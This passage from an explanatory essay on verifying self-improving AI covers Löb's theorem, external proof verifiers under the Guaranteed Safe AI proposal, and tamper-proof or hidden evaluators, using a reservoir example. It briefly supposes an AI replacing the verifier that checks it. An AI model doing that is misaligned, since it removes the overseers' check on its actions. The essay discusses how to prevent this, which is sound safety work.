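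This argument allows some uncertainty at every step and doesn't require proofs of soundness, but someone still has to define *X* and establish the inequality. A critic asked where the statistical guarantees would come from, since every change of context could invalidate what earlier tests had shown. Another participant thought the condition described the problem more than solved it. The student replied that the condition at least suggests a rule, such as accepting a risk only if the system expects to learn enough from it to reduce later risks.

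Fallenstein and Soares offered proofs as a model of reliable reasoning, not as a forecast of how AI would work, so language models don't refute their defence of logic. Still, some researchers have moved closer to the student's view. In 2016 Soares accepted most of the doubt about practical AI, and by 2025 Demski and colleagues were studying trust between agents that choose by expected utility.

### A verifier outside the agent

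Other proposals use proofs without requiring an AI to verify its own reasoning. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose combining a mathematical model of the world, a specification of acceptable effects, and a verifier. The verifier must supply a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification if the world behaves as the model describes.

A separate verifier can avoid self-reference, depending on what it has to approve. Suppose the AI that controls the reservoir must attach a proof of safety to each action, and a fixed program checks the proof before the gates move. The program checks only particular proofs, so it never needs a general statement about its own soundness, and nobody has to understand how the AI found each proof.

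The designers may also want a guarantee that no action that passes the check will ever cause a flood. They then need to know that the verifier's theory is reliable, which the theory can't prove about itself. But they can prove it once, in a stronger theory, as Myreen and Davis did when they used HOL4 to verify Milawa.

As with Fallenstein and Kumar's operating system, the obstacle returns if the AI can replace the verifier itself. Designers can prevent this by making the verifier impossible to modify, or by having people approve each replacement. Zhang and colleagues similarly suggest that coding agents include a part they can't change, which can evaluate and halt the rest of the agent. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a self-improvement scheme, modelled on the Gödel machine, in which the axioms and the utility function come from outside as read-only data.

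Systems that rely on tests face a similar choice about what to keep out of the agent's reach. According to *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget*, a system called AIDE² accepts a change to itself only after a hidden evaluation. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) describes the Red Queen Gödel Machine, in which a reviewer evolves together with the coding agent. No theorem rules this out, but the reviewer's standards may drift along with the agent's habits, so it matters that the full Polyglot test still follows the review.

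The graduate student also sketched a way to verify a new program with very little mathematics. For the reservoir, we could divide the possible water levels into a hundred bands and list, for each band, every band the water could reach next under the new program. We could then search the list for any sequence of steps that leads from the present level to an overflow. If the list omits no real possibility and the search finds no such sequence, the reservoir is safe at every later step. As with loop invariants, people can supply the induction over time themselves. The student thought an AI could choose successors simple enough for this kind of check.

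A defender of MIRI's approach replied that nobody could check the millionth successor in such detail, because it might work on principles that the first designers don't understand. The designers, and each AI in the line, would need a general argument that all later systems are safe, so the problem posed by Löb's theorem would return.

A fixed verifier partly avoids this difficulty. If it has to approve every action, nobody needs to know how the millionth successor works, because a proof from a very capable system is no harder to check than the same proof from a simple one. But the successor can use only what the world model describes. If it discovers a better way to control the water, but the method depends on something outside the model, it can't use the method until people revise the model.

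The verifier also can't detect a mistake in the model or the specification. If the model leaves out a drain that can become blocked, the verifier may approve an action that causes a flood, even though every step of the proof is valid.
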